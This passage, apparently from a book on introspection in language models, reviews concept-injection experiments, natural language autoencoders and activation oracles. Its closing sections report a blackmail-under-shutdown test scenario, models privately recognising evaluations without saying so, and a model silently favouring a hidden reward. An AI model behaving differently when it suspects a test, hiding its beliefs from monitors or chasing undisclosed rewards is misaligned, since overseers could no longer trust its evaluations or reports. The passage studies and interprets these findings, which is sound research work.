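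None of the tests on the three main models met the standard. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the two interventions had changed its activations by unequal amounts, and the design could not separate which option the expert chose from whether that choice matched the model's answer. Eftekharizadeh does not conclude that explanations never draw on the real causes of answers. A failed test shows only that one intervention at one place did not establish that they do. The claim that a particular pathway carries the information can fail a test, but researchers can hardly test every pathway, so the general claim that a model has some access to its reasons is much harder to refute.

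The addition study meets this standard better as evidence of how the model calculates. Replacing one last-digit feature with another changed the final digit to the one expected from the new feature, which a general disturbance would be unlikely to do. But the study does not show which parts of the model produced the sentence about carrying.

### How the two cases differ

The shopper and the model both draw on explanations that people share. She learned from other people what makes stockings good, and the model learned from human text how people add. But a person who says she carried the one probably learned to add that way, and may have gone through those steps. The model's explanation and its method of adding have different origins, so the fact that people usually carry the one is no reason to think the model does.

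A person explaining her choice has to rely on memory, and after a few minutes she may have lost information she had when she chose. But when a model explains an answer in the same conversation, the activations from its work on the question can still influence what it writes, so if its explanation doesn't reflect them, that is not because they have faded.

Nisbett and Wilson allow that some shoppers may also have denied the effect of position because they did not want to look silly. Training can reward a model for answers that sound sensible, which may have a similar result. But the addition study gives no reason to think the model had a true account available and withheld it.

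The biggest difference is how researchers can check the explanations. With shoppers, they compare groups of people and infer what usually matters, because they cannot return one shopper to the moment before her choice and change one thing in her head. With a model, they can rerun exactly the same words with one internal feature changed. They can even insert a concept into its activations and ask whether it notices anything unusual.

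## A language model asked about a concept planted in its activations

Anthropic's researchers could check Claude's account of how it had added 36 and 59 only by tracing the steps, which they could do only in part. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) avoids this problem by putting a known concept into a model's activations and then asking the model whether anything is there, a method he calls "concept injection". For the concept of bread, it works as follows.

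1. Lindsey gives the model the request "Tell me about bread" and copies its activation at one layer, at the last position before the answer.
2. He does the same with many other words and subtracts the average of those activations from the one for bread. Whatever the requests have in common largely cancels out. The list of numbers that remains is the "concept vector" for bread.
3. In a new conversation, a researcher tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its neural network and will do so on half the trials. He then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
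4. From just before this question until the end of the answer, Lindsey adds the vector to the model's activations at the same layer.

If *a* is the activation at some position, *v* the concept vector and *α* the strength, the model continues from *a* + *αv* instead of *a*. Nothing in the conversation mentions bread. Lindsey did this with 50 randomly chosen words. In Claude Opus 4.1, the method worked best at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, with a strength of 2 or 4.

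Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the answers. To succeed, the tested model had to answer coherently, report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and name the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that had already started writing about bread could infer from its own text that something was wrong, as could anyone else who read it.

### How often the models succeeded

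At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials, and the other Claude models less often. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one. Variants trained to avoid refusing requests sometimes gave many false alarms. So did the base models, which had not been trained to act as assistants, and none of these base models did better than chance. Lindsey ran the tests before Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, so these rates describe older models.

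Most trials failed. When the vector was weak, the model usually denied that anything was there, sometimes in words that the vector had plainly influenced, such as "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When the vector was too strong, the model wrote about the concept as if it were part of its surroundings, or produced nonsense. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

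Other researchers have repeated the experiment on models whose weights anyone can download. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, planted 821 concepts in two large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, planted 500 in the smaller Gemma 3 27B. They suspected that training models to refuse requests also teaches them to deny having thoughts, so they also tested a version of Gemma after removing the activation pattern that leads it to refuse.

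| Model | Answered yes, concept planted | Answered yes and named the concept | Answered yes, nothing planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B without the refusal pattern | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The figures for Qwen and Llama come from the best layer for each measure and leave out incoherent answers. The figures for Gemma come from a fairly weak injection, and at twice that strength the ordinary version answered yes about 39% of the time. The percentages therefore can't be used to rank the models, but every model answered yes much more often when a concept had been injected.

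### What the answers get right and what they add

When "constellations" was planted, Opus 4.1 replied that it detected an injected thought about constellations. It said that Orion and the Big Dipper were "appearing vividly", as if someone had just turned the concept on. Lindsey says that the experiment can verify only that something was there and which concept it was, and that the rest of such a reply may be confabulation.

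Naming the concept only partly answers the question about content. The concept of bread is neither true nor false, so naming it does not give a truth condition in the way that "she thinks the shop is shut" does. Lindsey leaves open whether the method would work with whole propositions.

The remark about Orion appearing vividly sounds like a report of form, like Ana's remark that she pictured the shutter. Lindsey added a list of numbers at one layer, and the experiment doesn't show whether that list produced anything like a picture. With "algorithms" planted, the model wrote about neural pathways being activated. This is closer to the truth, but the researcher had already told it that he was injecting patterns of neural activity.

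Calling a thought "injected" means saying that it came from outside, and the prompt supplied this idea too. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, could tell what had been done to it. They added a vector only while the model processed the first part of the conversation, and removed it before asking. In some conversations they told the model the truth, and in others they said falsely that they had retrained its weights to favour a concept. When they also supplied a text arguing that models can introspect, the model's accuracy was 70% with the true story and 84% with the false one. (These figures average its accuracy with and without an injection, so guessing gives 50%.) Its "yes" therefore did not show which process had taken place.

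Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one with the switched photographs. He showed the model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and wrote the model's answer himself, for example "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident. But if he had planted the vector for bread while the model was processing the sentence, it more often said that it had meant the word, and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Planting the vector after the answer did not have this effect, so the model's reply depended on activations from before the word appeared. Nobody has shown the same for the people who defended a photograph they had rejected. The model's claim that it had meant the word was still false, because Lindsey had chosen the word.

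### A general shift towards "yes"

To check whether a strong vector simply pushes a model towards "yes" whatever the question, Lindsey planted the same vectors and asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers no. The model did not say yes more often.

The suspicion can be correct in small models. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) measured how far a planted vector moved Llama-3.1-8B from "no" towards "yes", both when they asked about an injected thought and when they asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The two shifts were almost identical across 40 combinations of layer and strength (*r* = .999). The researchers subtracted one from the other, as Eftekharizadeh's standard for such evidence requires, and found no remaining shift specific to the question about injected thoughts.

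They then devised tests that a model could not pass just by tending to answer "yes". In one, they add a vector at the positions of one of five numbered sentences, and the model has to give that sentence's number. Guessing is right 20% of the time. At the best layer and strength, Llama-3.1-8B was right about 88% of the time. With ten sentences, its average over all settings was only 16.8%, compared with 10% for guessing. When it had to say which of two sentences had received the stronger vector, its average was 44.1%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The ability seems real but confined to a few settings. The disturbed sentence might also simply draw the model's processing towards its number, without the model representing that anything has been disturbed.

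Lederman and Mahowald used control questions closer to the original. With a concept planted at one of the better layers of Qwen3-235B, the model said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Both rates were lower than the rate at which it reported an injected thought at that layer. But at many other layers, it was as likely to say that someone had injected a thought into a different model, about which it had no evidence, as into itself. In an earlier version of their paper, they had taken the gap between its answers about itself and its answers about another model as evidence of direct access. They lost confidence in this when they found that the questions about the other model had also been longer, and that the model also rarely said yes to equally long questions about itself.

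The best evidence that a planted vector doesn't merely push the model towards "yes" comes from inside Gemma. Macar and colleagues reasoned that if a single direction in the activations produced the answer, reversing a vector that worked should stop it working. They took pairs of concepts that the model often detected and planted the difference between the two vectors, and then its reverse. In 23.3% of the pairs, both produced a "yes". They also found units they call "gates", which promote the answer "no" and are most active when nothing has been planted. A planted vector activates many earlier units, and these suppress the gates. When the researchers restored the gates' normal activity, the rate of "yes" fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. In this model, "yes" therefore depends on something like a detector for unusual activity. The detector seems to develop in the training that follows the base model,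 because the base model answered "yes" about 40% of the time whether or not anything was planted.

### Detecting something without knowing what

When Qwen3-235B said that a concept had been planted but named the wrong one, it answered "apple" in 74.8% of cases. "Apple" was also Llama's most frequent wrong answer, at 21.3%. Lederman and Mahowald found that the wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant things, unrelated to the planted concept. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without having access to what it is. On this account, a model first reports an anomaly and then produces a word for it, which is "bread" if the vector pushes it hard enough towards talking about bread, and otherwise whatever noun it produces most readily.

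The wrong guesses alone are weak evidence for this, because a mechanism that recognised the concept on some trials and failed completely on others would also leave the model guessing when it failed. Two other results add support. Wrong words appeared about 12 words into the answer, while right ones appeared between 15 and 43 words in, depending on the layer. And when the researchers stopped adding the vector before the answer began, detection hardly changed, but at later layers the model named the concept much less often. At earlier layers, stopping made no clear difference to the naming, so continuing to add the vector does not explain every correct answer.

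On Dretske's account, people know by introspection what they think, but not that they think it. These models seem to do the opposite, reporting that there is a "thought" but having to guess its content. If so, they are an exception to the idea that introspection yields only reports of content, though an odd one, since the only other thing they report is that something is unusual.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more trace of the content. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B a numbered list of nine concepts in shuffled order and asked which one they had planted, so that a tendency to say "death" would not produce the right number. They then read off the answer favoured at a late layer, before the final stages of processing. In the best condition, this answer was right for "programming" 99.9% of the time and for "death" 89% of the time, but never for "cats" or "bread". Overall, the answers carried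 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about which concept was planted. In the same condition, though, the model did no better than chance at saying whether any concept had been planted, which is much closer to Dretske's picture. Lederman and Mahowald object that a planted concept may persist in the activations and affect the answer without the model recognising it as planted, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this.

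### What reaches the answer

The same model's activations contained much more than its answers revealed. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues converted the activations at each layer into the word the model would have produced if processing had ended there. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layer 60 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last few layers. Without any helpful text, the final probability was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without one. With the text arguing that models can introspect, it was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one. The same text had the reverse effect on Llama-3.3-70B, whose accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9%. A "no" from one of these models is therefore poor evidence that its activations contain no trace of a planted concept.

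Detection also seems to depend on whether a concept has a convenient word. Macar and colleagues measured how strongly each concept vector would favour the concept's own name if fed straight into the final step that selects a word. This correlated at .605 with the direction in the activations that best separated concepts Gemma often detected from those it usually missed. The correlation does not show that a model needs a word to detect something, and Lindsey's results suggest that it does not. When he planted random vectors, which stand for nothing in particular, Opus 4.1 still reported an injection in 9 of 100 trials, though only at a much higher strength. Concept vectors with their signs reversed worked about as well as ordinary ones, and in response the model named things such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", with no pattern Lindsey could find.

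A reversed vector for bread may have no name in English, but the model supplies a noun anyway because it is asked what the thought is about. Churchland said that people introspect with whatever concepts they have, and a model answering this question is similarly limited to the words people use for the contents of thoughts. To describe the rest of an activation, researchers have to use other methods, such as training a separate network to translate it.

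### What should count as introspection

Researchers disagree about whether any of this is introspection, partly because they define the word differently. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) propose a "lightweight" definition. A model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. The model does not need better access to its states than others have. If people know their own minds by interpretation, as Carruthers holds, a model that works out its state from its own earlier text may be introspecting too.

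Siyuan Song and colleagues object that another model, or a person, could read the same text and draw the same conclusion. Lindsey quotes their definition, under which a process is introspective only if it gives more reliable information about a system's internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less, and without special knowledge of the situation. This is closer to the ordinary idea of introspection.

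Lindsey's successful trials meet both definitions. The reports are accurate, they depend on the planted vector, and an outsider reading the conversation has no evidence of the injection until the model answers. Suppose half the trials contain an injection, as the model is told in the prompt. An outsider guessing before the answer will be right half the time, while a model that detects a fifth of the injections and never gives a false alarm will be right 60% of the time. The model has this small advantage only because the outsider cannot see its activations. An engineer who could compare them with normal ones would probably do far better, so the verdict depends on whether an advantage over someone without that access counts as special knowledge.

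One of the failures counts as introspection under one definition but not another. When "amphitheaters" was planted at a late layer, Opus 4.1 first denied any injection, then wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its typical mental state, and only then said that it detected an injected thought. Its final report was accurate and caused by the vector, so it meets Comsa and Shanahan's definition. It fails Song's test because any reader could have drawn the same conclusion from the stray word.

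Both definitions seem too broad in another case. Lindsey imagines stimulating a model so that it tends to say "love", then asking what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes it finish with "love". The report is accurate and caused by the state, and an outsider could not have predicted it, but the model need not have represented anything about itself. Lindsey therefore also requires the report to come from an internal representation of the state as a state, such as "a thought about love". He acknowledges that he has no direct evidence of such a representation. He tests for it indirectly by asking the model about injected thoughts, because stimulating it to say "bread" does not by itself make it answer "yes".

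According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel make a similar demand in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) and argue that current models do not meet it. They found that models which detect injections could not reliably tell a change to their activations from a matching change to their input text. This suggests that the models have a general anomaly detector, like Gemma's, that does not represent where the anomaly lies. Lindsey had found that Opus 4.1 could copy a sentence exactly and, when he asked a different question, name the concept he had planted while it was processing that sentence. But he specified in each question which of the two to report, so the model never had to work out whether a concept came from the text or elsewhere.

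### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, use a third definition, on which a model introspects if it has access to facts about itself that nobody could derive from its training data alone. The fact that the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6 does not qualify, because it follows from arithmetic. They studied facts about how a model would behave in a hypothetical situation. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour, trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour, and compared the two models' predictions of what the first would do. The first model's predictions were more accurate. However, models struggled to predict anything that depended on a long output, such as a story, and the training did not carry over to related tasks.

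This probably does not meet Comsa and Shanahan's definition, which requires a description of an internal state or mechanism. "I would choose the first option" describes what the model would do. If a disposition to choose the first option counted as an internal state, nearly every correct prediction about oneself would be introspective. Lindsey prefers to call such abilities self-modelling and to keep "introspection" for access to current states.

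By Song's definition, whether the first model has privileged access depends on which outsider it is compared with. Song and colleagues found that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that being the same model gave no advantage beyond that similarity. The first model beat the second, which seems to show access that the second lacked, but that access is not privileged if a very similar model could predict the first just as well with the same amount of computation. Li and colleagues' results with close relatives of a model suggest the same.

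The first model may also have predicted its answer by working through the question and using the answer it reached, which is close to the transparency method. Ana can also be more reliable than an observer about what she believes by looking only at the world, so Song's definition may count her answer as introspective even though she examined none of her own states.

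## Translating a model's activations into sentences: natural language autoencoders

A model asked about a concept planted in its activations usually misses it, but most of the models tested had no training in answering such questions. Researchers can instead train a separate model to put activations into words, but for most activations nobody knows the right answer to grade it against. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) get round this by having another model rebuild the activation from the words alone. Someone who reads no Italian might similarly check an Italian translation by asking a second translator to turn it back into English.

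An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a more compact code. In a natural language autoencoder, the code is a few short paragraphs of English.

### Training by translating back

The system has two parts. Both start as copies of the target, which is the model whose activations the researchers want to describe. The target does not change.

1. The target processes a text, and the researchers copy its activation *h* at one position. For Claude, they usually took it from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.
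2. The "verbalizer" receives *h* in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes a description.
3. The "reconstructor" reads the description, without seeing *h* or the original text, and computes an estimate of the activation, *ĥ*.

The aim is to make the average squared distance between the activation and the estimate as small as possible:

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

Each round of training moves the reconstructor's estimates closer to the real activations and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to small errors in those estimates.

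The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained. If *h̄* is the average of all the activations, the fraction is:

1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

A reconstructor that always outputs *h̄*, whatever the description, scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. A score of 0.7 means the squared error is 30% of the error from always outputting *h̄*.

Unmodified copies of the target could not do this. The verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on summaries. To make these, they cut off ordinary texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list what a language model must be "thinking about" there to predict the next words. They admit that this prompt is leading. The system explained about 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance after this stage, and 0.6 to 0.8 after the main training.

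*L* does not require the descriptions to be readable. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. The summaries, together with a penalty for drifting from their style, keep the output in ordinary English. The summaries also strongly influence whether the output is plausible. Michael Zhang and Alex Turner tested this in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* by starting a system on entirely implausible summaries. It rebuilt activations nearly as well as the other systems did, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

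Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested descriptions in settings where they could anticipate what an activation would contain, such as a user's occupation, and found that the descriptions became more informative during the main training. But some gains were small. On one set of classification questions, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

### The planned rhyme

The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model tends to end the second line with "rabbit". They applied the verbalizer to the activation at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, and the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. This suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme.

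To test this, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one estimate from the other:

Δ = *ĥ*(mouse version) − *ĥ*(rabbit version)

They then added a vector to the model's activation at the line break. The vector pointed in the direction of Δ, and its length was a chosen fraction *α* of the activation's length. When *α* was at least 0.5, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, such as one ending with "a mouse in a house of a cat".

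This shows that the reconstructor can turn a description of a mouse rhyme into a change that promotes one. It is weaker evidence that the original activation contained a plan for "rabbit", because the researchers supplied the word "mouse" and the reconstructor might have produced much the same Δ even if the first description had been wrong. Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the mouse version did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme. The same replacement consistently changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's rhyme, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning by other methods. That agreement between methods is the best reason to think the rhyme was planned.

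### A text that would suit the activation

Besides a rabbit, the description at the line break mentioned a header that read "Foolish poetry!", a request for help in fixing a poem, and somebody painting in a white jacket. None of these three details was in the prompt. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, treats the white jacket as a hallucination.

The description is wrong about the prompt, but it fits a piece of light verse, about to end with a rabbit, that could have put a model into roughly this state. Dennett described notional worlds in a similar way, by asking what surroundings would suit the subject as she is now. The training probably explains the resemblance. It started with summaries of texts, and the reconstructor's prompt presents each description as if it were a text to be summarised. A good way to get the reconstructor into a certain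 state is to describe a passage that would produce that state.

The output is therefore close to a content report. It identifies an activation by describing how the text would be if the activation represented it correctly, just as "the shop is shut" identifies Ana's belief by describing the shop. It also leaves out much of what a content report leaves out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no insight into the geometry of the model's representations or the algorithms the model uses, which are matters of form and process.

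One difference is that "Ana thinks" names a kind of state, while a description of a text usually does not. If the verbalizer describes a verse that will end with "rabbit", the model may be planning to write the word or only expecting it. Byrne faced the same problem with the runner who knows that the marathon will wear down her shoes, since she expects the damage without intending it.

### Two kinds of error

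Suppose a neighbour tells us that Ana thinks the shop is shut, and we find it open. Either the neighbour is wrong about Ana or Ana is wrong about the shop, and we can't tell which by checking the shop.

A statement in a verbalizer's output can be false in the same two ways. The verbalizer may have misdescribed the activation, or it may have correctly described an activation that misrepresents the input. The second probably happened with early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied in Russian to a message written entirely in English. The descriptions suggested that the model took the writer's first language to be Russian. The table sets out the possibilities, assuming that the writer was a native English speaker.

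| The activation represents the writer as | The description gives the writer as | Does it fit the input? | Does it fit the activation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | Yes | Yes |
| English | Russian | No | No |
| Russian | Russian | No | Yes |
| Russian | English | Yes | No |

Checking the description against the input gives the same result in the second and third rows, although the verbalizer made a mistake only in the second. In the fourth row, the verbalizer made a mistake but its description passes. The check therefore measures how well the description fits the input, which shows how well it fits the activation only if the activation is correct. Anthropic's advice that factual hallucinations are easy to catch by checking the original text depends on this condition.

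Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also recommend trusting claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring positions, because they found these claims are more often true of the text. But if a model is persistently wrong about its user, a false claim will recur too.

Other evidence can separate the two errors. In the Russian case, the model answered in Russian, which would be a strange coincidence if only the verbalizer had introduced the language. The message mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations where the model switched to five different languages, the descriptions referred to the right language well before the reply began and rarely to other foreign languages. The researchers later found training examples in which someone had translated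 the prompt into English and left the answer in the original language. A model trained on these would have learned to detect signs of a user's "real" language.

Invented details look more like the first error. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give the example of a text about a performer, Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. A single description of the activation gave his name as both Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell. The activation could in principle have represented a wrong name, but it is unlikely to have represented several incompatible ones. More probably, it represented that the topic was a person's real name without specifying the name, and the verbalizer made names up. A notional world can leave a person's full name unspecified, as a novelist can, but a verbalizer that has learned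 to quote examples will tend to write one.

### What the score rewards

Lek and colleagues counted such claims in descriptions from the four systems that Anthropic released for open models. They had another language model split each description into claims and compare them with the source text. They left out predictions of later text and claims about hidden computation, because neither could be checked against the source. To test whether the descriptions were useful, they had a model pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates, using only the description.

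| Target model | Claims the source contradicted or did not support | Share of the description these claims took up | Correct continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 99.0% |

So a description can be mostly wrong about its source and still contain enough information to identify the right continuation almost every time. But these percentages don't measure how often descriptions are wrong about the activation, because a claim the source doesn't support may still be true of the activation.

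Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had expected further training to reduce false claims. On average, deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in their Claude systems, and it rose when Lek and colleagues trained new systems for three open models. Lek and colleagues combined the rate of unsupported claims and the number of writing defects into one index, which correlated with the variance explained at between .78 and .96. Over the same period, the descriptions became more useful for telling similar texts apart. The two groups' results on false claims may differ because of the models or because of how the researchers judged claims.

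In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that such results follow from what the score measures. A successful reconstruction shows that the description has enough information to identify the activation, but a false description can also identify it. A friend can find Ana in a crowd by looking for "the woman with the empty bag" even if the bag has a loaf in it. In an experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions picked out the right activation from 40 candidates 95.0% of the time, and 94.9% of the time after the researchers made one claim in each description false.

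In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) reversed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in the released system for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. He calls this a lower bound, because the test often missed even a topic that was known to be in the activation. Paraphrasing did little harm to the reconstruction, but hiding the words that carried the content made it much worse, so it seems to depend on the gist. He also found that the specific facts were largely missing from the activations, which supports the idea that the verbalizer invents details to fill gaps.

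Dingeto found a worse possibility in small artificial systems where he knew exactly what each activation contained. The two parts developed private codes, in which the verbalizer wrote something false and the reconstructor relied on it. When he switched to a reconstructor that had not trained with that verbalizer, the false wording lost most of its effect, while true claims kept theirs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their own systems for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling them and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the systems probably do not depend on secret patterns in the wording. But a code that uses false claims could survive these changes, because a false claim keeps its meaning when it is paraphrased or translated.

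The score can also fail to reward a true and informative statement. Lek and colleagues illustrate this with an activation that is equally likely to point in one of four directions:

(1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1)

Suppose the activation is (1, 0) and the verbalizer writes only "horizontal". This is true and rules out half the possibilities, but the reconstructor must still output a single vector of length 1. If it outputs (1, 0), its squared error is 0 when the activation is (1, 0) and 4 when the activation is (−1, 0), an average of 2. Without any description, the same output gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2 across the four possible activations, which also average 2.

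No other answer does better. If *μ* is the average of the activations that remain possible, the smallest average error that a reconstructor can achieve is:

2 − 2‖*μ*‖

The two horizontal directions cancel out, as do all four directions together, so *μ* is zero in both cases. The verbalizer gets no reward for saying "horizontal", but it would get a reward for naming the exact direction.

Lek and colleagues therefore propose a different reward. They blur the activation with random noise and give the blurred version to the reconstructor along with the description. If the blurred activation lies between right and up, "horizontal" now helps, because it rules out up. Systems trained with this reward kept most of their usefulness and made fewer unsupported claims. For Gemma-3-12B, the share of claims that were unsupported fell from 77.8% to 60.8%. But most claims remained unsupported for all three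 models, and the new reward does not directly require them to be true either.

### Asking questions of an activation

An activation oracle is a model that receives activations and a question, and answers in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on about a million examples. In some, the oracle had to answer questions about the instructions in a conversation, and in others it had to classify a text or predict the words next to the position the activations came from. The correct answers came from existing data or from the text itself, so training did not need a reconstructor.

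An oracle might succeed by recovering the input and reasoning from it. To rule this out, the researchers used models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The word was not in the input, but the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. In another test, models learned invented biographies, and the oracle received activations from a sentence that contained only a person's name. It answered questions about that person correctly about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Oracles can therefore report some information stored in a model's weights, but not reliably.

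Asking a question lets the researcher choose the topic, but the question can also suggest an answer. If a researcher asked whether the model took a user to be Russian, the answer might be a plausible guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to the verbalizer's mention of Russian because nobody had asked about it.

Further training on the model under investigation can make an oracle worse. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from models that were hiding a word. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the ordinary model named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model that hid a different word named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model that hid the same word only 35%. The researchers could still detect the word inside these last oracles, so the oracles had received the information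 but often left it out of their answers. Perhaps they learned to disregard the trace of the word because it was present throughout training, whatever the question was. Whatever the cause, an oracle's failure to mention something is poor evidence that the activation lacks it.

An oracle's stated confidence is also a poor guide to whether its answer is right. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, asked four oracles for a secret word and then for their confidence from 0 to 100. A well-calibrated oracle would be right 80% of the time when it gave a confidence of 80. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, although it was right in only 21.7% of cases, and another was on average more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

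The oracles' free answers left out some of the available information. When Torrielli and colleagues had the first oracle choose from a list of 20 possible words, its accuracy rose to 59.0%. In free answers, it had often produced generic words such as "secret" or "password". Asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the most common answer came up also gave a much better measure of confidence. But an investigator who does not know what a model is hiding has no list of candidates, so can use only the second method.

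### "Believed, but did not say"

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how it behaves in invented situations. In one, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. If Claude recognises the situation as a test, its good behaviour may show little about what it would do otherwise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that their method revealed cases in which Claude "believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated". In one run of the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 mentioned no suspicion, but the verbalizer's description included the remark that this felt like a constructed scenario.

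To measure this more widely, Anthropic took 50 random positions from each of Claude's responses and counted a conversation as "aware" if the description of at least one position referred to a test. More than 5% of conversations counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 Claude never mentioned being tested. Anthropic reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for a well-known set of programming problems, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations.

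The researchers then did two things that should change how strongly Claude suspects a test. First, they derived vectors from a prompt announcing a test. Adding these vectors to Claude's activations raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting them lowered it. Second, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same every time, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

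These results support the claim that Claude's activations contain information about whether a situation looks like a test, and that the verbalizer can detect it. They do not show that Claude believes it is being tested. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that represented only artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond the same way to all three comparisons. A teacher can recognise an exam question without thinking she is sitting an exam. In one set of fifty ordinary conversations, the measure flagged two. Both were about designing evaluations, so the model was evidently representing tests as a topic.

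The descriptions don't show whether the model believes them. A model could represent the situation described by "this is a safety evaluation context" because it accepts the description, because it is considering it, or because the text resembles other texts that the description fits. Saying that the model "believed" it was being evaluated therefore adds an attitude that the description does not contain.

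A different experiment gives some evidence that such states affect what Claude does. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a line of code in its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the descriptions to say that even numbers brought a penalty, and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions. It gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when steered with a random vector. This improves on the rhyme experiment because the edit did not contain the resulting answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captures a belief about the situation. Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards a certain output, could explain the result equally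 well. The effect was also fragile. The model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

They could also ask Claude afterwards whether the conversation was a test. They are wary of this because the question might lead Claude to combine clues for the first time, and Claude would then report a belief that the question had produced. Gertler's rain example raised the same worry about the transparency method. The verbalizer receives only one activation from the original response, so it has less information to draw inferences from, though it too might infer more than the activation contains.

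The measure can't be checked for accuracy because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say, Claude's real belief is unobservable. They say their percentages are useful only for comparing one evaluation with another. In the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate at which Claude said it suspected a test, and even positions next to such a remark often showed no sign of suspicion. Sampling more positions and using better verbalizers might correct that, but it wouldn't settle whether a state that represents a test is a belief. That depends on how the rest of the system uses the state and on which criteria for belief one accepts.

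## Listing an AI system's beliefs and goals: Chalmers's proposal

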